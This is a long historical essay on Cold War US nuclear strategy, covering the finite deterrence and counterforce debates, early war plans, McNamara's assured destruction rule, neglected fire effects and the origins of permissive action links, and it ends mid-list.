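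Burke took up the term the same month in a paper for his admirals, *Views on Adequacy of U.S. Deterrent/Retaliatory Forces* (1959). His main objection to counterforce was that it had no stopping point. The Soviets could always build more military targets, including fake ones, and the United States would have to build more weapons to cover them. He argued that American intelligence would never locate them all. If the Soviets attacked first, many of the bases would be empty by the time American weapons arrived, so counterforce could work only as a surprise attack. The Soviet government, the Communist Party's control system and Soviet industry, by contrast, made up a limited list of targets.

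Burke admitted that hitting industrial centers "means killing a lot of people", but he argued that counterforce would kill even more, because destroying bases required large weapons exploding on the ground, which would spread fallout over a wide area. Smaller weapons exploding in the air could wreck an industrial center. He also thought submarines would give political leaders time to judge an ambiguous warning, because they would not lose their missiles by waiting.

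Burke settled on a force of about 40 submarines with 16 missiles each, along with some bombers and land-based missiles. In early 1960 officials told Maurice Stans, President Eisenhower's budget director, that Polaris could destroy 232 targets, which was "sufficient to destroy all of Russia". When Stans asked why the country then needed the other missiles, the bombers and the overseas bases, he was told, by his account, that this was "someone else's problem".

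### RAND's case for striking military forces

The Air Force's supporters saw finite deterrence as a way of saving money. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), an article in the Air Force Association's magazine with the same title as Wohlstetter's essay, called it "a facile way of keeping defense expenditures down". General Thomas White, the Air Force's chief of staff, wanted to embarrass the Navy with its own past statements against bombing cities, but his assistant could not find any.

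Albert Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen, who had worked together on the bomber base studies, gave a more careful reply in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (RAND memorandum RM-2373, 1959). They understood the Navy's side to be threatening about 10 million Soviet deaths. The Soviet Union had lost more than twice as many people in World War II and had recovered. By the comparison of risks in Wohlstetter's essay, Soviet leaders might accept such a loss again if they believed the United States was about to strike first and kill 150 million. To deter them even then, the United States had to be able to threaten many times 10 million deaths and economic damage lasting at least a generation.

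This may have been unfair to the Navy. By RAND's own figures, 10 million was a little over a tenth of the Soviet urban population, and the Navy's 1957 guide came to about a fifth. The two numbers are not quite comparable because RAND counted deaths and the Navy counted casualties, which can include the wounded. Neither side could test how many deaths would deter a Soviet leader.

Wohlstetter and Rowen had a better argument about what happens if deterrence fails. An accident or miscalculation might start a war however good the deterrent was, and a country with no means of limiting the damage could lose 160 million people. In their scenario of a war that the Soviets began by miscalculation in 1963, about 60 million Americans would die if the United States had protected its bombers and missiles better, acquired a modest counterforce capability and sheltered its air defenses. Fallout shelters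 would reduce the number to about 30 million. They expected some readers to see little difference between 60 and 160 million deaths, and pointed out that it amounted to 100 million lives.

They also answered Burke's point about empty bases, arguing that a sensible enemy would attack with only some of its force, partly to avoid giving warning and partly to keep something to bargain with. There would still be bombers and missiles to hit.

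The casualty estimates do not show how many lives counterforce alone would have saved, because RAND changed three things at once. Wohlstetter and Rowen acknowledged a danger that Air Force officers seldom mentioned. The better a country can limit damage to itself, the more its enemy has to fear a first strike, which gives the enemy a reason to strike first. They thought the risk was tolerable because the Soviets could probably kill 40 or 50 million Americans even after an American first strike, and no president would accept that lightly.

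Wohlstetter and Rowen agreed with the advocates of finite deterrence that the United States should not destroy every Soviet city at once. The remaining cities would be hostages, giving Soviet leaders a reason to stop fighting. For this to work, the president had to be able to control his forces for days, and the Soviet leaders had to keep some control over theirs. Wohlstetter and Rowen wanted much more money for communications and command centers, faster production of protected missiles and a larger strategic budget. They expected the Air Force to keep the major role.

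### Kaufmann and the no-cities idea

Andrew Marshall and Herbert Goldhamer, also at RAND, were working on the same problem. They had taken up an older proposal by their colleague Bernard Brodie to strike military targets and leave cities alone. They chose William Kaufmann, an articulate political scientist who had joined RAND in 1956, to make the case for it. *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li, 2018), a thesis based on Kaufmann's papers, describes how he did so.

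In Kaufmann's version, the United States would attack Soviet bases and missile sites, avoid the cities and hold back a reserve strong enough to destroy them later. Soviet leaders would know that their cities would survive only as long as American ones did. Kaufmann cared most about the effect on allies. Few people in Paris or Bonn could believe that an American president would sacrifice New York for them. If American cities had a reasonable chance of surviving, the promise to defend Europe would become easier to believe.

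In February 1960 Kaufmann applied this argument to Polaris in a letter to General White. The missiles had small warheads and poor accuracy, and a submarine gave away its position when it fired. Relying mainly on submarines that could only hit cities, he wrote, would "appear almost to invite the Soviets to engage in limited aggression". He saw a modest role for Polaris and admitted that nobody had yet fully compared its costs with those of land-based weapons.

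When the generals asked for more, Kaufmann recruited two young econometricians to compare a counterforce strategy that spared cities with the Navy's plan to destroy them and the Strategic Air Command's "optimum mix" of military and urban targets. They estimated that sparing cities would save 100 million lives compared with the alternatives. Daniel Ellsberg, another RAND analyst, was unimpressed by the figure, which depended on the assumption that the Soviets would spare American cities too.

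### What the first war plan contained

While the analysts argued, officers were writing the war plan. Burke wanted the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, to draw up the list of targets. In August 1960 Eisenhower instead put the commander of the Strategic Air Command in charge of a joint planning staff in Nebraska. Burke told the Secretary of the Navy that Air Force leaders were "smart and ruthless" and that the target list would be enormous. Navy officers would join the staff, but he thought they would have little or no influence.

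The first Single Integrated Operational Plan, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961. It aimed over 3,200 weapons at more than a thousand targets, most of them military, and gave priority to Soviet nuclear forces.

One reason for the high number was a rule that planners had to be 95 percent sure of destroying any target that directly threatened the continental United States. If a single weapon has a 75 percent chance of getting through and destroying its target, two weapons raise the chance to only about 94 percent, so the planners must send a third. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, adds that the planning staff used every weapon the services supplied, and that nobody in the Defense Department was responsible for deciding whether the plan needed so many.

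In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs reported that the full force would kill 54 percent of the Soviet population and about 104 million people in China. Even the alert force, the smaller part that could launch quickly, would kill about 80 million Soviet citizens. Yet an American first strike would severely damage only an estimated 42 percent of the Soviet Union's strategic attack forces, which weakened the hope that counterforce could protect American cities.

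| | Finite deterrence | Counterforce without attacks on cities | SIOP-62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Government centers and industry | Bombers, missiles and other military forces | Mostly military forces, especially nuclear ones |
| Soviet and Chinese cities | The main threat | Spared at first and held hostage | 199 hit by the alert force, 295 by the full force |
| Size of force | About 40 submarines, plus some bombers and land-based missiles | Larger than planned in 1959 | Over 3,200 weapons |
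| Weapons held back | Submarines could wait and fire gradually | A reserve able to destroy the cities | Planners assigned every weapon the services supplied |

SIOP-62 therefore combined RAND's military targets with the Navy's urban ones, but it had neither the Navy's limit on numbers nor Kaufmann's reserve.

The plan also assumed at least an hour's warning of a Soviet attack, as the White House aide Carl Kaysen pointed out in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum to President Kennedy's military adviser. With an hour, the United States could launch almost 1,500 weapons, and with 28 hours, about 3,400. Rear Admiral George Miller had complained in January that the plan would be useless if the bases and command centers had already been destroyed, and he proposed moving nuclear forces out to sea. His superiors in the Navy agreed with much of his paper but thought it looked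 self-interested. One of them, Rear Admiral Thomas Moorer, wrote that the Air Force was too entrenched to permit such a shift in funding.

### McNamara hears both sides

Robert McNamara heard both arguments within three weeks of becoming Secretary of Defense. On January 26, 1961, he spent the day with analysts from the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a Pentagon body that drew its civilian staff from the Institute for Defense Analyses. They briefed him on WSEG-50, a report they had finished the month before. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, they had concluded that counterforce alone was not a reliable way to prevent unacceptable damage, even if the United States struck first. They also thought both countries should be able to keep forces capable of retaliating. The group worked for no single service, so its doubts are harder to dismiss than the Navy's.

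WSEG-50 also criticized minimum deterrence, another name for finite deterrence, because the threat was not credible enough. Burr thinks the spoken briefing may have been more favorable to the Navy's idea than the written report. McNamara was impressed by the suggestion that a Polaris fleet might be enough.

On February 10 McNamara heard a briefing by Kaufmann. Charles Hitch and Alain Enthoven, the two RAND economists who had joined the Pentagon, arranged it, according to an account on the history site Weapons and Warfare. The briefing influenced him more than WSEG-50 did. By May he was asking the Joint Chiefs about putting several options into the war plan. Lemnitzer (1961) replied for the chiefs in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara* that they wanted greater control over how the United States responded and less destruction that did not serve its aims.

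In September McNamara sent Kennedy his recommendations for nuclear forces through 1967 in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. He rejected two extremes. One was a "full first strike capability", which he defined as a force so strong that the Soviets could no longer do severe damage in return. The other was "minimum deterrence", a force that could destroy most of Soviet urban society after an attack but could not strike back at Soviet military forces. He wrote that deterrence might fail, and that the United States would then need to hit the Soviet forces that could do further damage. He also doubted that a threat to cities alone would protect allies.

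Burr calls the second part of this something of a straw man, and the Navy's papers support him. Johnson's analysts reserved weapons for military targets, and Burke wanted to keep Soviet bomber bases on the target list for the time being. But the Navy gave those targets second priority, and McNamara's worry about accidental war was a real objection to its whole approach.

McNamara still supported 41 submarines with 16 missiles each, almost exactly what Burke had asked for before retiring that summer. As in Kaufmann's plan, he wanted them mainly as a reserve to threaten Soviet cities while other weapons attacked military forces. McNamara later changed his mind, and in 1986 he wrote that 500 or fewer warheads were enough for deterrence.

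The Air Force was not satisfied either. In *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS*, its new chief of staff, LeMay (1961), complained to the Secretary of the Air Force that McNamara rejected minimum deterrence but cut the weapons the services had requested. Officials then gave up on an agreed statement of national strategy. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, a guide to the documents of the period, records an objection that the draft did not adequately address the problems of counterforce. The Joint Chiefs feared that too many restraints would weaken the military's "offensive spirit". McNamara reportedly decided that a finished paper was not worth six to eight weeks of arguing inside the Pentagon.

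### The Ann Arbor speech and the Air Force's requests

Kaufmann, who had left RAND in 1961 to teach at MIT while consulting for the Pentagon, drafted a secret speech on the doctrine for McNamara to give at a meeting of NATO allies in Athens in May 1962. McNamara told them that the United States would aim mainly at Soviet military targets, not cities. He liked the speech so much that he wanted to give a public version at the University of Michigan's commencement in Ann Arbor that June.

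Kaufmann advised against giving the speech. Ellsberg, who reviewed another aide's draft, thought it greatly overstated how well anyone could control a nuclear war, and he went back to Kaufmann's text. McNamara gave the speech anyway, and most of the reaction was hostile. In it he also argued for central control of the alliance's nuclear weapons, which offended the British and the French, who had or were building their own. Enthoven later described the policy as "a last desperate hope to make the best of a catastrophe", though McNamara had made it sound more like a plan.

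McNamara himself doubted, with good reason, that the Soviets would spare American cities. Many military targets lay near cities, and fallout would have killed large numbers of people wherever the bombs landed. Soviet commanders watching hundreds of warheads arrive could not easily have told that the Americans were showing restraint.

The doctrine also turned out to be expensive. Deborah Shapley's biography of McNamara, *Promise and Power* (1993), describes how the Air Force used counterforce to justify requests for more Minuteman intercontinental missiles, the B-70 bomber and Skybolt, a bomber-launched missile. Strategic forces already took $15 billion of a $45 billion defense budget, and McNamara had just realized that his buildup had to stop. Burke had predicted this in 1959, because if the goal is to destroy the enemy's weapons, every new Soviet missile is a reason to buy another American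 one.

By December 1963 McNamara was recommending 1,000 Minutemen, and the Air Force wanted 250 or 750 more. McNamara told the president that the extra missiles would not "significantly improve the outcome of the war for us". By then he was judging the size of the force by a different measure, assured destruction, meaning how much of Soviet society the United States would destroy in retaliation. Counterforce remained in the war plan, and most of the plan's targets were still military.

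### Selective strikes return in the 1970s

SIOP-63 replaced the first war plan in August 1962, two months after the Ann Arbor speech, according to the Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964). Ten years later, President Nixon was still looking for an option smaller than a massive attack. His Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, set up a panel under the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, to review the plan.

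In its May 1972 report, the Foster panel sorted nuclear attacks by size. Essentially all the existing options were what it called Major Attacks. The panel proposed adding selective and limited attacks, in the hope that the two sides could stop a war early. If they could not, the United States would try to destroy whatever the enemy needed to recover afterward. That meant attacking industry and, in practice, the people who lived near it.

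Nixon adopted the approach in January 1974 in National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242). A few months later Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, who had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the 1960s, issued more detailed instructions to the military. Like Kaufmann's ideas, they called for limited attacks and control over escalation. But Schlesinger described the limited options only in general terms and gave exact requirements only for the larger attacks, such as moderate damage to about 70 percent of the facilities in the Soviet or Chinese war-supporting economy. Planners could require up to a 90 percent chance of destroying a target, and sometimes more, and they ignored damage from fire.

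The result was a new war plan, SIOP-5, which took effect in early 1976 without any limited strikes. When President Carter came to office the next year, his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, learned that the Joint Chiefs had prepared only a few limited strikes and that the options for retaliation still called for massive ones. Carter ordered more flexibility in Presidential Directive 59, signed in July 1980. Commanders followed it loosely at best. Some of the new options were supposed to spare cities but would have destroyed them anyway.

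Burr attributes the gap to how the government supervised the planners. The staff in Nebraska turned a few pages of presidential guidance into thousands of assignments for particular weapons, and no civilian office checked the result. Pentagon civilians gained some control over the plan only in the mid-1980s, and they did not review it thoroughly until after the Cold War.

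## Assured destruction: a budget yardstick that became a doctrine's name

After the Ann Arbor speech, Strategic Air Command's leaders asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Kaufmann, who was still advising McNamara, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001) that the secretary kept asking him, "What's the ceiling on this thing?" Counterforce did not provide one, so McNamara's staff had to find another reason to limit the number of missiles.

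Before 1961 nobody in the Pentagon had the job of finding such a reason. Enthoven told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that military officers decided what forces the country needed without thinking about money, while the comptroller managed the money and was not supposed to question the requirements. Enthoven's Systems Analysis Office did both. His analysts were cleared to study intelligence on Soviet forces, and he had learned at RAND to ask what another dollar would buy.

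In the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), a draft memorandum to President Johnson, McNamara recommended spending $27.3 billion over five years instead of the $50.5 billion the services had proposed. To cut their request by nearly half, he needed a rule that he could defend before Congress.

### Two tests for a new weapon

McNamara's rule used two concepts. Assured destruction meant the ability to absorb a well-planned surprise attack and still destroy the attacker as a functioning society. Damage limitation meant the ability to reduce the harm an enemy could do to American people and industry by destroying Soviet weapons before launch, shooting them down in flight, or sheltering the population.

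Assured destruction had priority over limiting damage to the United States. McNamara wrote in 1965 that the country must have an assured destruction capability whatever it cost, and his staff calculated that capability under pessimistic assumptions about how well American weapons would survive and work. Once the country had enough weapons to meet the requirement, any additional ones had to save more American lives than the same money spent on shelters or radars. A general who wanted another 200 Minuteman missiles therefore had to show either that the existing force could no longer destroy Soviet society or that the new missiles were the cheapest way to protect Americans.

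The first test needed a number, and the number changed.

| Date | Soviet population to kill | Soviet industry to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1963 | 30 percent (68 million people) | 50 percent |
| December 1964 | 25 percent (55 million people) | More than two-thirds |
| 1968 | 20 to 25 percent | 50 percent |

The 1963 figures, which also included the destruction of 150 cities and the Soviet government's controls, come from a memo by the budget director, Gordon (1963), *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*. McNamara gave the second set in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. He admitted that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter an attack, and offered his figures as a reasonable assumption. The following year he wrote that the United States could not and need not state the level precisely.

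### Where the curve bends

Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith explained the final figures in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), and the State Department summarizes their argument in its published history of the period. They calculated the effects of various numbers of American weapons reaching their targets after a Soviet attack. They counted the weapons in one-megaton equivalents, the number of one-megaton bombs that would do about the same damage over an area.

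| Equivalents delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15 percent | 59 percent |
| 200 | 52 | 21 percent | 72 percent |
| 400 | 74 | 30 percent | 76 percent |
| 800 | 96 | 39 percent | 77 percent |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44 percent | 77 percent |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47 percent | 77 percent |

The first hundred weapons kill 37 million people and the second hundred another 15 million. Each additional hundred kills about 11 million between 200 and 400 weapons, and fewer than 2 million between 1,200 and 1,600. Damage to industry levels off sooner because industry is more concentrated than the population. Raising the force from 400 to 1,600 weapons destroys only one more percentage point of industry.

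The industrial half of the 1968 requirement had no effect on the size of the force, since 100 weapons were enough to destroy more than half of Soviet industry. The population half required 200 to 300 delivered weapons, but the Pentagon bought far more. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, McNamara's staff wanted bombers, land-based missiles and submarines each to be able to deliver 400 megatons, so that any one of them could meet the requirement if the other two failed. All three together would deliver 1,200 megatons and kill 44 percent of the Soviet population, compared with 30 percent for one alone.

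Enthoven and Smith called the threshold "a judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense", which the president and Congress had accepted. The threshold fell roughly where more weapons began to add much less destruction. Stopping there makes sense if that much destruction is enough to deter, but a curve of destruction against weapons cannot show whether it is. The cost of killing the next fifth of the Soviet population would not have deterred a leader who could tolerate losing the first. Kaufmann later called assured destruction a "white lie" and "a device to try to fend off the Air Force". Still, the Air Force had no better way of deriving its own numbers, and the Pentagon's pessimistic assumptions left a large margin for error.

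### One thousand Minutemen

The history of the Minuteman force suggests that its size was decided before its rationale. According to the State Department, McNamara recommended 1,000 Minutemen in 1961 and justified them by counterforce. In 1963 he used assured destruction to justify a similar force.

Carl Kaysen, the White House aide who had earlier criticized the war plan, noticed the change. In October 1963 he compared the three annual budgets in comments to Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, which the State Department has published. The Pentagon planned for 1,987 long-range ballistic missiles in 1961, 2,163 in 1962 and 1,972 in 1963. Over the same period, the main argument moved from counterforce to limiting damage and then to assured destruction, while the estimated number of Soviet targets fell.

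McNamara was then planning 1,200 Minuteman missiles for 1969, and Kaysen thought the Pentagon's own figures supported 950 almost as well. The extra 250 mattered only if six separate things went wrong at once, among them stronger Soviet defenses, a larger Soviet force and less reliable American missiles. Kaysen generously gave each of these an even chance, which made the chance of all six one in 64. He asked how much the country should pay to insure against that, when the extra missiles would cost about a billion dollars over five years.

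That December, Gordon made a similar case to Johnson using the Pentagon's latest table. Under the assumptions the Pentagon expected to hold, U.S. submarines and bombers could kill half the Soviet population without any Minutemen. Under the pessimistic assumptions, 950 Minutemen just missed the requirement and 1,000 just met it. Increasing the force to 1,400 raised deaths only from 30 to 33 percent of the population. Gordon proposed slowing the program without reducing its eventual size. One objection he listed was that Congress and the public might resist a budget with no further buildup in nuclear forces.

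Kaysen suspected that McNamara had settled on the smallest numbers the services would accept. He also didn't want to give the administration's opponents an issue, and he predicted that Enthoven would respond by changing the rationale and keeping the figures. Bundy reached a related conclusion in his 1988 book *Danger and Survival*. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, quotes him in *Assured Destruction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) as saying that McNamara chose "a number that Congress would find acceptably large". Bundy added that critics wanted fewer missiles, but that the politically important alternatives came from the Air Force and ranged from 2,400 to 10,000.

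Assured destruction therefore didn't produce the figure of 1,000, but it helped McNamara keep to it. He cut the later goal of 1,200 and was still holding the force at 1,000 in 1966. However, the rule limited missiles more effectively than warheads, and it could justify new weapons even though he had adopted it to refuse them. That year, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* recommended new missiles for both submarines and silos, each carrying several warheads that could strike separate targets. McNamara reasoned that the Soviets might build a large missile defense, and that the United States would need more warheads to be sure of getting enough through it.

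### What Kent's study implied for defenses

In early 1964 Enthoven's office set up a group to examine 18 questions about nuclear forces. Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general on the staff of Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director, thought the group had too many people and no method. Brown agreed and told him to study damage limitation himself. Kent describes it in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), which RAND published.

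Kent's team divided America's population and industry into circles with a radius of about five miles, roughly the area a one-megaton bomb would destroy, and ranked them by value. They assumed that the Soviets would always choose the targets that gave the most destruction per missile and would adjust their attack to any American defense. The United States could spend money on shelters, missile defense, attacks on Soviet missiles, hunting submarines and bomber defense. The best mix was reached when another dollar would save the same number of lives in each. If a dollar saved more lives in shelters than in radars, planners should move money from radars to shelters until the difference disappeared.

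The team calculated that, in one case, the United States would have to spend $28 billion to keep 70 percent of Americans alive. Missile defense would take $12.8 billion of this, attacks on Soviet missiles about $6 billion, shelters $5.2 billion, bomber defense about $3 billion and submarine hunting about $1 billion.

Shelters were the cheapest protection only at first. According to the Department of Defense's *Damage Limiting* (1964), an earlier study for Brown's office, fallout shelters for everyone would cost $5.8 billion and raise the share of people who would survive a 400-missile attack from 30 to 52 percent. Adding blast shelters in the 100 largest metropolitan areas would cost $16.6 billion more and save another 8 percent, so each percentage point would cost about eight times as much as with fallout shelters.

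The Soviets could also respond by building more missiles. Kent's team found that to maintain a 70 percent survival rate, the United States would have to spend about two dollars to offset every dollar the Soviets spent on them, and about six dollars to maintain 90 percent. McNamara concluded that the United States would probably lose such a race, and he pointed out that a 70 percent survival rate still meant more than 60 million dead. He proposed a treaty to limit nationwide defenses on both sides, which might then lead to limits on offensive weapons. The two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defenses in 1972.

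The cost ratios depended on estimates of Soviet prices. Kent's published report used the official ruble-dollar exchange rate, which gave a favorable-looking ratio of 0.8 to one at 70 percent. The team reached two to one by assuming that Soviet missiles cost about as much as American ones. The direction of the result is easier to trust than the exact figure, because saving the last few cities requires many interceptors and an attacker can choose where to concentrate.

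McNamara's memorandum of December 1964 still lists damage limitation as an objective, as do those of the next two years, although Kent remembered that the 1964 memorandum quietly dropped it. McNamara did scale the objective back. In 1966 he rejected any attempt to keep American deaths very low against the heaviest possible Soviet attack, while leaving room for cheaper measures and a light defense against China. *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966) lists missile defense among the issues on which he and the Joint Chiefs still differed.

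Kent also had to defend the study against his own service. He had persuaded Brown and Enthoven to plan on one Minuteman for each Soviet silo, up from none. An Air Force major general wanted two, and argued that each missile had a 90 percent chance of destroying its silo. Kent replied that a second missile would then add only 9 percentage points, compared with 24 at his own estimate of 60 percent. The general's higher estimate weakened his case for more missiles. LeMay, who had opened the meeting by saying he meant to demote Kent to colonel, saw the mistake and let the matter drop.

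### How a sizing rule came to look like the war plan

McNamara had tried to prevent confusion at the start. He told the president in 1963 that his calculation was "not a reflection of our actual targeting doctrine in the event deterrence fails". The calculation estimated the damage the force could do to Soviet cities if all the surviving weapons the test required were used against them.

But that warning was in a secret document, while the calculation appeared every year in McNamara's public statements to Congress. Even military leaders had trouble working out his views. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966) records that in April 1966 the chairman asked his staff to collect McNamara's scattered remarks on "Assured Destruction vs Damage Limiting" and several other subjects into one paper.

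McNamara's public wording made matters worse. In January 1968 he said that deterrence must remain the cornerstone of American strategic policy, and that it required both the ability to destroy an attacker as a modern nation and an unwavering will to retaliate. A listener could reasonably conclude that the United States planned to destroy Soviet society. Four years later, *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972), a Hudson Institute report for the Pentagon's research office, treated the belief that America must keep an assured destruction capability as itself the cornerstone of that policy.

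Donald Brennan, one of its three authors, had already given the idea its best-known name in a 1969 *New York Times* article, where he added "mutual" to "assured destruction" and pointed out that the initials spelled MAD. He objected to a system that would, if it failed, exterminate millions of innocent civilians "by intention", and he wanted defenses that might offer a way out of it. The acronym remained in use after his objection faded, and writers on AI have since imitated it.

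McNamara's rule for sizing nuclear forces required the United States to be able to destroy the Soviet Union, but it did not require Americans to remain vulnerable. Their vulnerability followed from Kent's finding that protection cost more than the weapons needed to overcome it. By adding "mutual" to "assured destruction," Brennan combined the rule with Kent's finding and made both sound like something officials had wanted.

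His report with Edward Boylan and Herman Kahn also made a more substantial criticism, that assured destruction would keep the peace reliably only if Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war in the same way. The three found no similar concept in published Soviet writing on strategy. They noted that the Soviets had not criticized Sentinel, an American plan to defend cities against missiles, although under assured destruction it should have alarmed them. The Soviets began complaining after the United States shifted the system toward protecting its missile silos, which should have reassured them. This is fair evidence that the Soviets reasoned differently, but it doesn't show that they would have accepted the loss of 50 million people.

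In an August 1963 estimate that Kaysen reproduced, the Pentagon projected that a retaliating force with 1,200 Minutemen could destroy 215 urban and industrial targets and about 1,000 military ones. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of the Strategic Air Command, later told Air & Space Forces Magazine, "We never targeted cities". That is true only in a narrow sense, because the first war plan had assigned weapons to industrial and government targets in many cities. Dougherty accepted that attacks on military-related targets would have killed tens of millions of civilians.

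The civilian analysts had much less power over targeting than over budgets. In the mid-1960s three of them reviewed the targeting plan and called it "ridiculous" to assign 200 warheads to suspected missile defenses near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia. Kent, by then working for the Air Force's chief of staff, calculated that if each Soviet interceptor had an 80 percent chance of success, only 480 of 1,000 warheads would get through defenses that had not been attacked first. If 200 of the warheads attacked the defenses first, 694 of the others would get through. He assumed 15 interceptors at each of 40 sites. Nobody knew the real numbers, and he expected the analysts to point that out. They declined to argue about numbers, and their report had no effect.

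### The missing fires

The deaths in these calculations came mainly from blast and fallout. The 1964 study for Brown's office concentrated on those two effects and set aside attacks designed to increase the heat from an explosion because planners had less confidence in them. A nuclear weapon also starts fires over a wide area, and at Hiroshima these merged into a firestorm.

In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Stanford scholar Lynn Eden argued that the omission went back to the Second World War. American airmen had planned to destroy particular factories with high explosives, so their target analysts collected data on how buildings respond to blast. Fire specialists worked on incendiary raids, but the blast analysts carried on after the war and turned their knowledge into vulnerability numbers, which planners could look up for each kind of target. Nobody produced an equivalent set for fire.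 Officials thought fire was too unpredictable to calculate, so they funded little of the research that might have made it calculable.

The omission of fire damage was large. Eden described a 300-kiloton weapon exploding over the Pentagon and starting a mass fire that would reach roughly three and a half to four and a half miles from the building and cover 40 to 65 square miles. The physicist Theodore Postol, whose work she used, had estimated in 1986 that such fires might kill two to four times as many people as the usual blast calculations predicted. Doubling the deaths in Enthoven and Smith's first row would mean that 100 delivered weapons killed about 30 percent of the Soviet population instead of 15 percent. McNamara's test would then have required perhaps half as many weapons.

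Planners had reasons for leaving fire out. It depends on haze, weather and what a city is made of, and Nagasaki burned less than Hiroshima. An officer who must be 90 percent sure of destroying a target cannot rely on an effect that is only likely, and a missile silo doesn't burn. Eden answered that a large weapon would ignite so much at once that the fire would create its own winds, making it more predictable than an ordinary city fire. Her argument is strongest for cities and much weaker for hardened military targets, which were an important part of the war plan. Researchers working for the Pentagon had developed methods for calculating fire damage by the early 1990s, but officials dropped the effort before the methods were used in war planning.

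A more cynical explanation for leaving out fire damage is that it benefited the Air Force, because weapons that seem to do less damage are needed in larger numbers. But McNamara's analysts wanted to refuse requests for more missiles, and counting fire would have given them one of their best arguments. They still based assured destruction on blast and fallout, which fits Eden's view that they had inherited the method along with the numbers.

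## Accidental detonation: from a RAND memorandum to locks and safety numbers

The measures that protected American bombers from a surprise attack also made accidents more dangerous. For most of the 1950s, airmen kept a bomb's nuclear core in a separate capsule and inserted it only when they might need the bomb. Sealed-pit weapons, which contain their nuclear material all the time, entered the stockpile in 1957, when the Strategic Air Command was already keeping loaded bombers on alert. The National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013) describes one result: in January 1958, a B-47 caught fire at a base in Morocco, and the plutonium in its bomb melted into the runway.

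That October Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, examined the danger in research memorandum RM-2251, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958). In an accidental detonation, a crash, fire, short circuit or mistake sets off the weapon without anyone intending it. In an unauthorized one, somebody sets it off on purpose without orders. Wire seals and guarded switches help prevent mistakes but do little to stop a person who wants to get past them. Iklé later recalled, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that an airman left alone with a weapon could have set it off.

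No weapon had ever detonated by accident, so Iklé could not estimate the risk from past detonations. Albert Madansky, a RAND statistician who worked with him, used Bayesian methods, which start from a prior belief about a probability and revise it as evidence comes in. Suppose 10,000 flights with nuclear weapons have ended safely and the Air Force plans 10,000 more. Someone who began by treating every accident rate as equally likely should now put the chance of a detonation on the planned flights at one half. Someone who began as confident as if they had already seen 990,000 safe flights should put it at 1 percent. Ten thousand safe flights are consistent with both estimates, so they do little to settle how large the risk is. If the Air Force plans 20,000 flights instead, the first estimate rises to two-thirds and the second to 2 percent. People can therefore disagree about the size of the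 risk and still agree that it grows with every flight, and in 1958 the number of weapons on alert was rising.

Iklé proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of sensors that keep a weapon from firing unless it is on a real mission.

### Sensors and a coded switch

Sandia's engineers were already working on sensors. In January 1958 an Air Force safety group reviewed a new missile warhead, the W49, and concluded that anyone who knew its circuits and had a little equipment, some time and the intent could detonate it. The group proposed relying on guards. Stevens (2001), an engineer who worked on the W49, recalls in his history of weapon safety, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, that his supervisor, Bob Peurifoy, rejected this at once. Peurifoy added a pair of switches that closed only when they detected the motion of a missile in flight,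 which a technician at a workbench would find hard to imitate.

An Army officer objected that switches operating during the warhead's fall back to earth might interfere with the Army's own arming equipment. Sandia turned them around so that they responded to the launch instead. Some engineers hurt the case for the sensors by calling them "goof-proofers", and a Sandia manager was told that the Air Force had no "goof-off" personnel. The Army never accepted that it needed the sensors.

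A sensor is no use in a weapon that does not move in a distinctive way, such as a demolition charge, which sits still until it explodes. Donald Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that could solve this problem because it closed only after receiving a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. In 1960 two Sandia colleagues described the switch in a routine briefing to Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos.

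### Congress visits the bases

That December, Agnew went to Europe as scientific adviser to members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress. U.S. law required the country to keep possession of the weapons it stationed with allied forces. The members found that a lone American officer often represented the United States. Chet Holifield, a California congressman, told a closed session in February 1961 that Italians who wanted to launch the Jupiter missiles on their soil only had to hit the American with a blackjack and take his key.

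Agnew saw that Sandia's switch could solve the committee's problem. If Americans held the code, an ally who seized a weapon could not easily use it. The committee recommended electronic devices of this kind to President Kennedy in February 1961.

The Pentagon set up three secret studies that year, and some participants thought guards were enough. The services also insisted on renaming the device from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link" (PAL). Stevens considers the change a subtle but critical reference to the quarrel between civilian and military officials over who would control the weapons.

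Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the choices in a memorandum of May 29, 1962, printed with the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He distinguished four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

1. stopping a mentally disturbed individual
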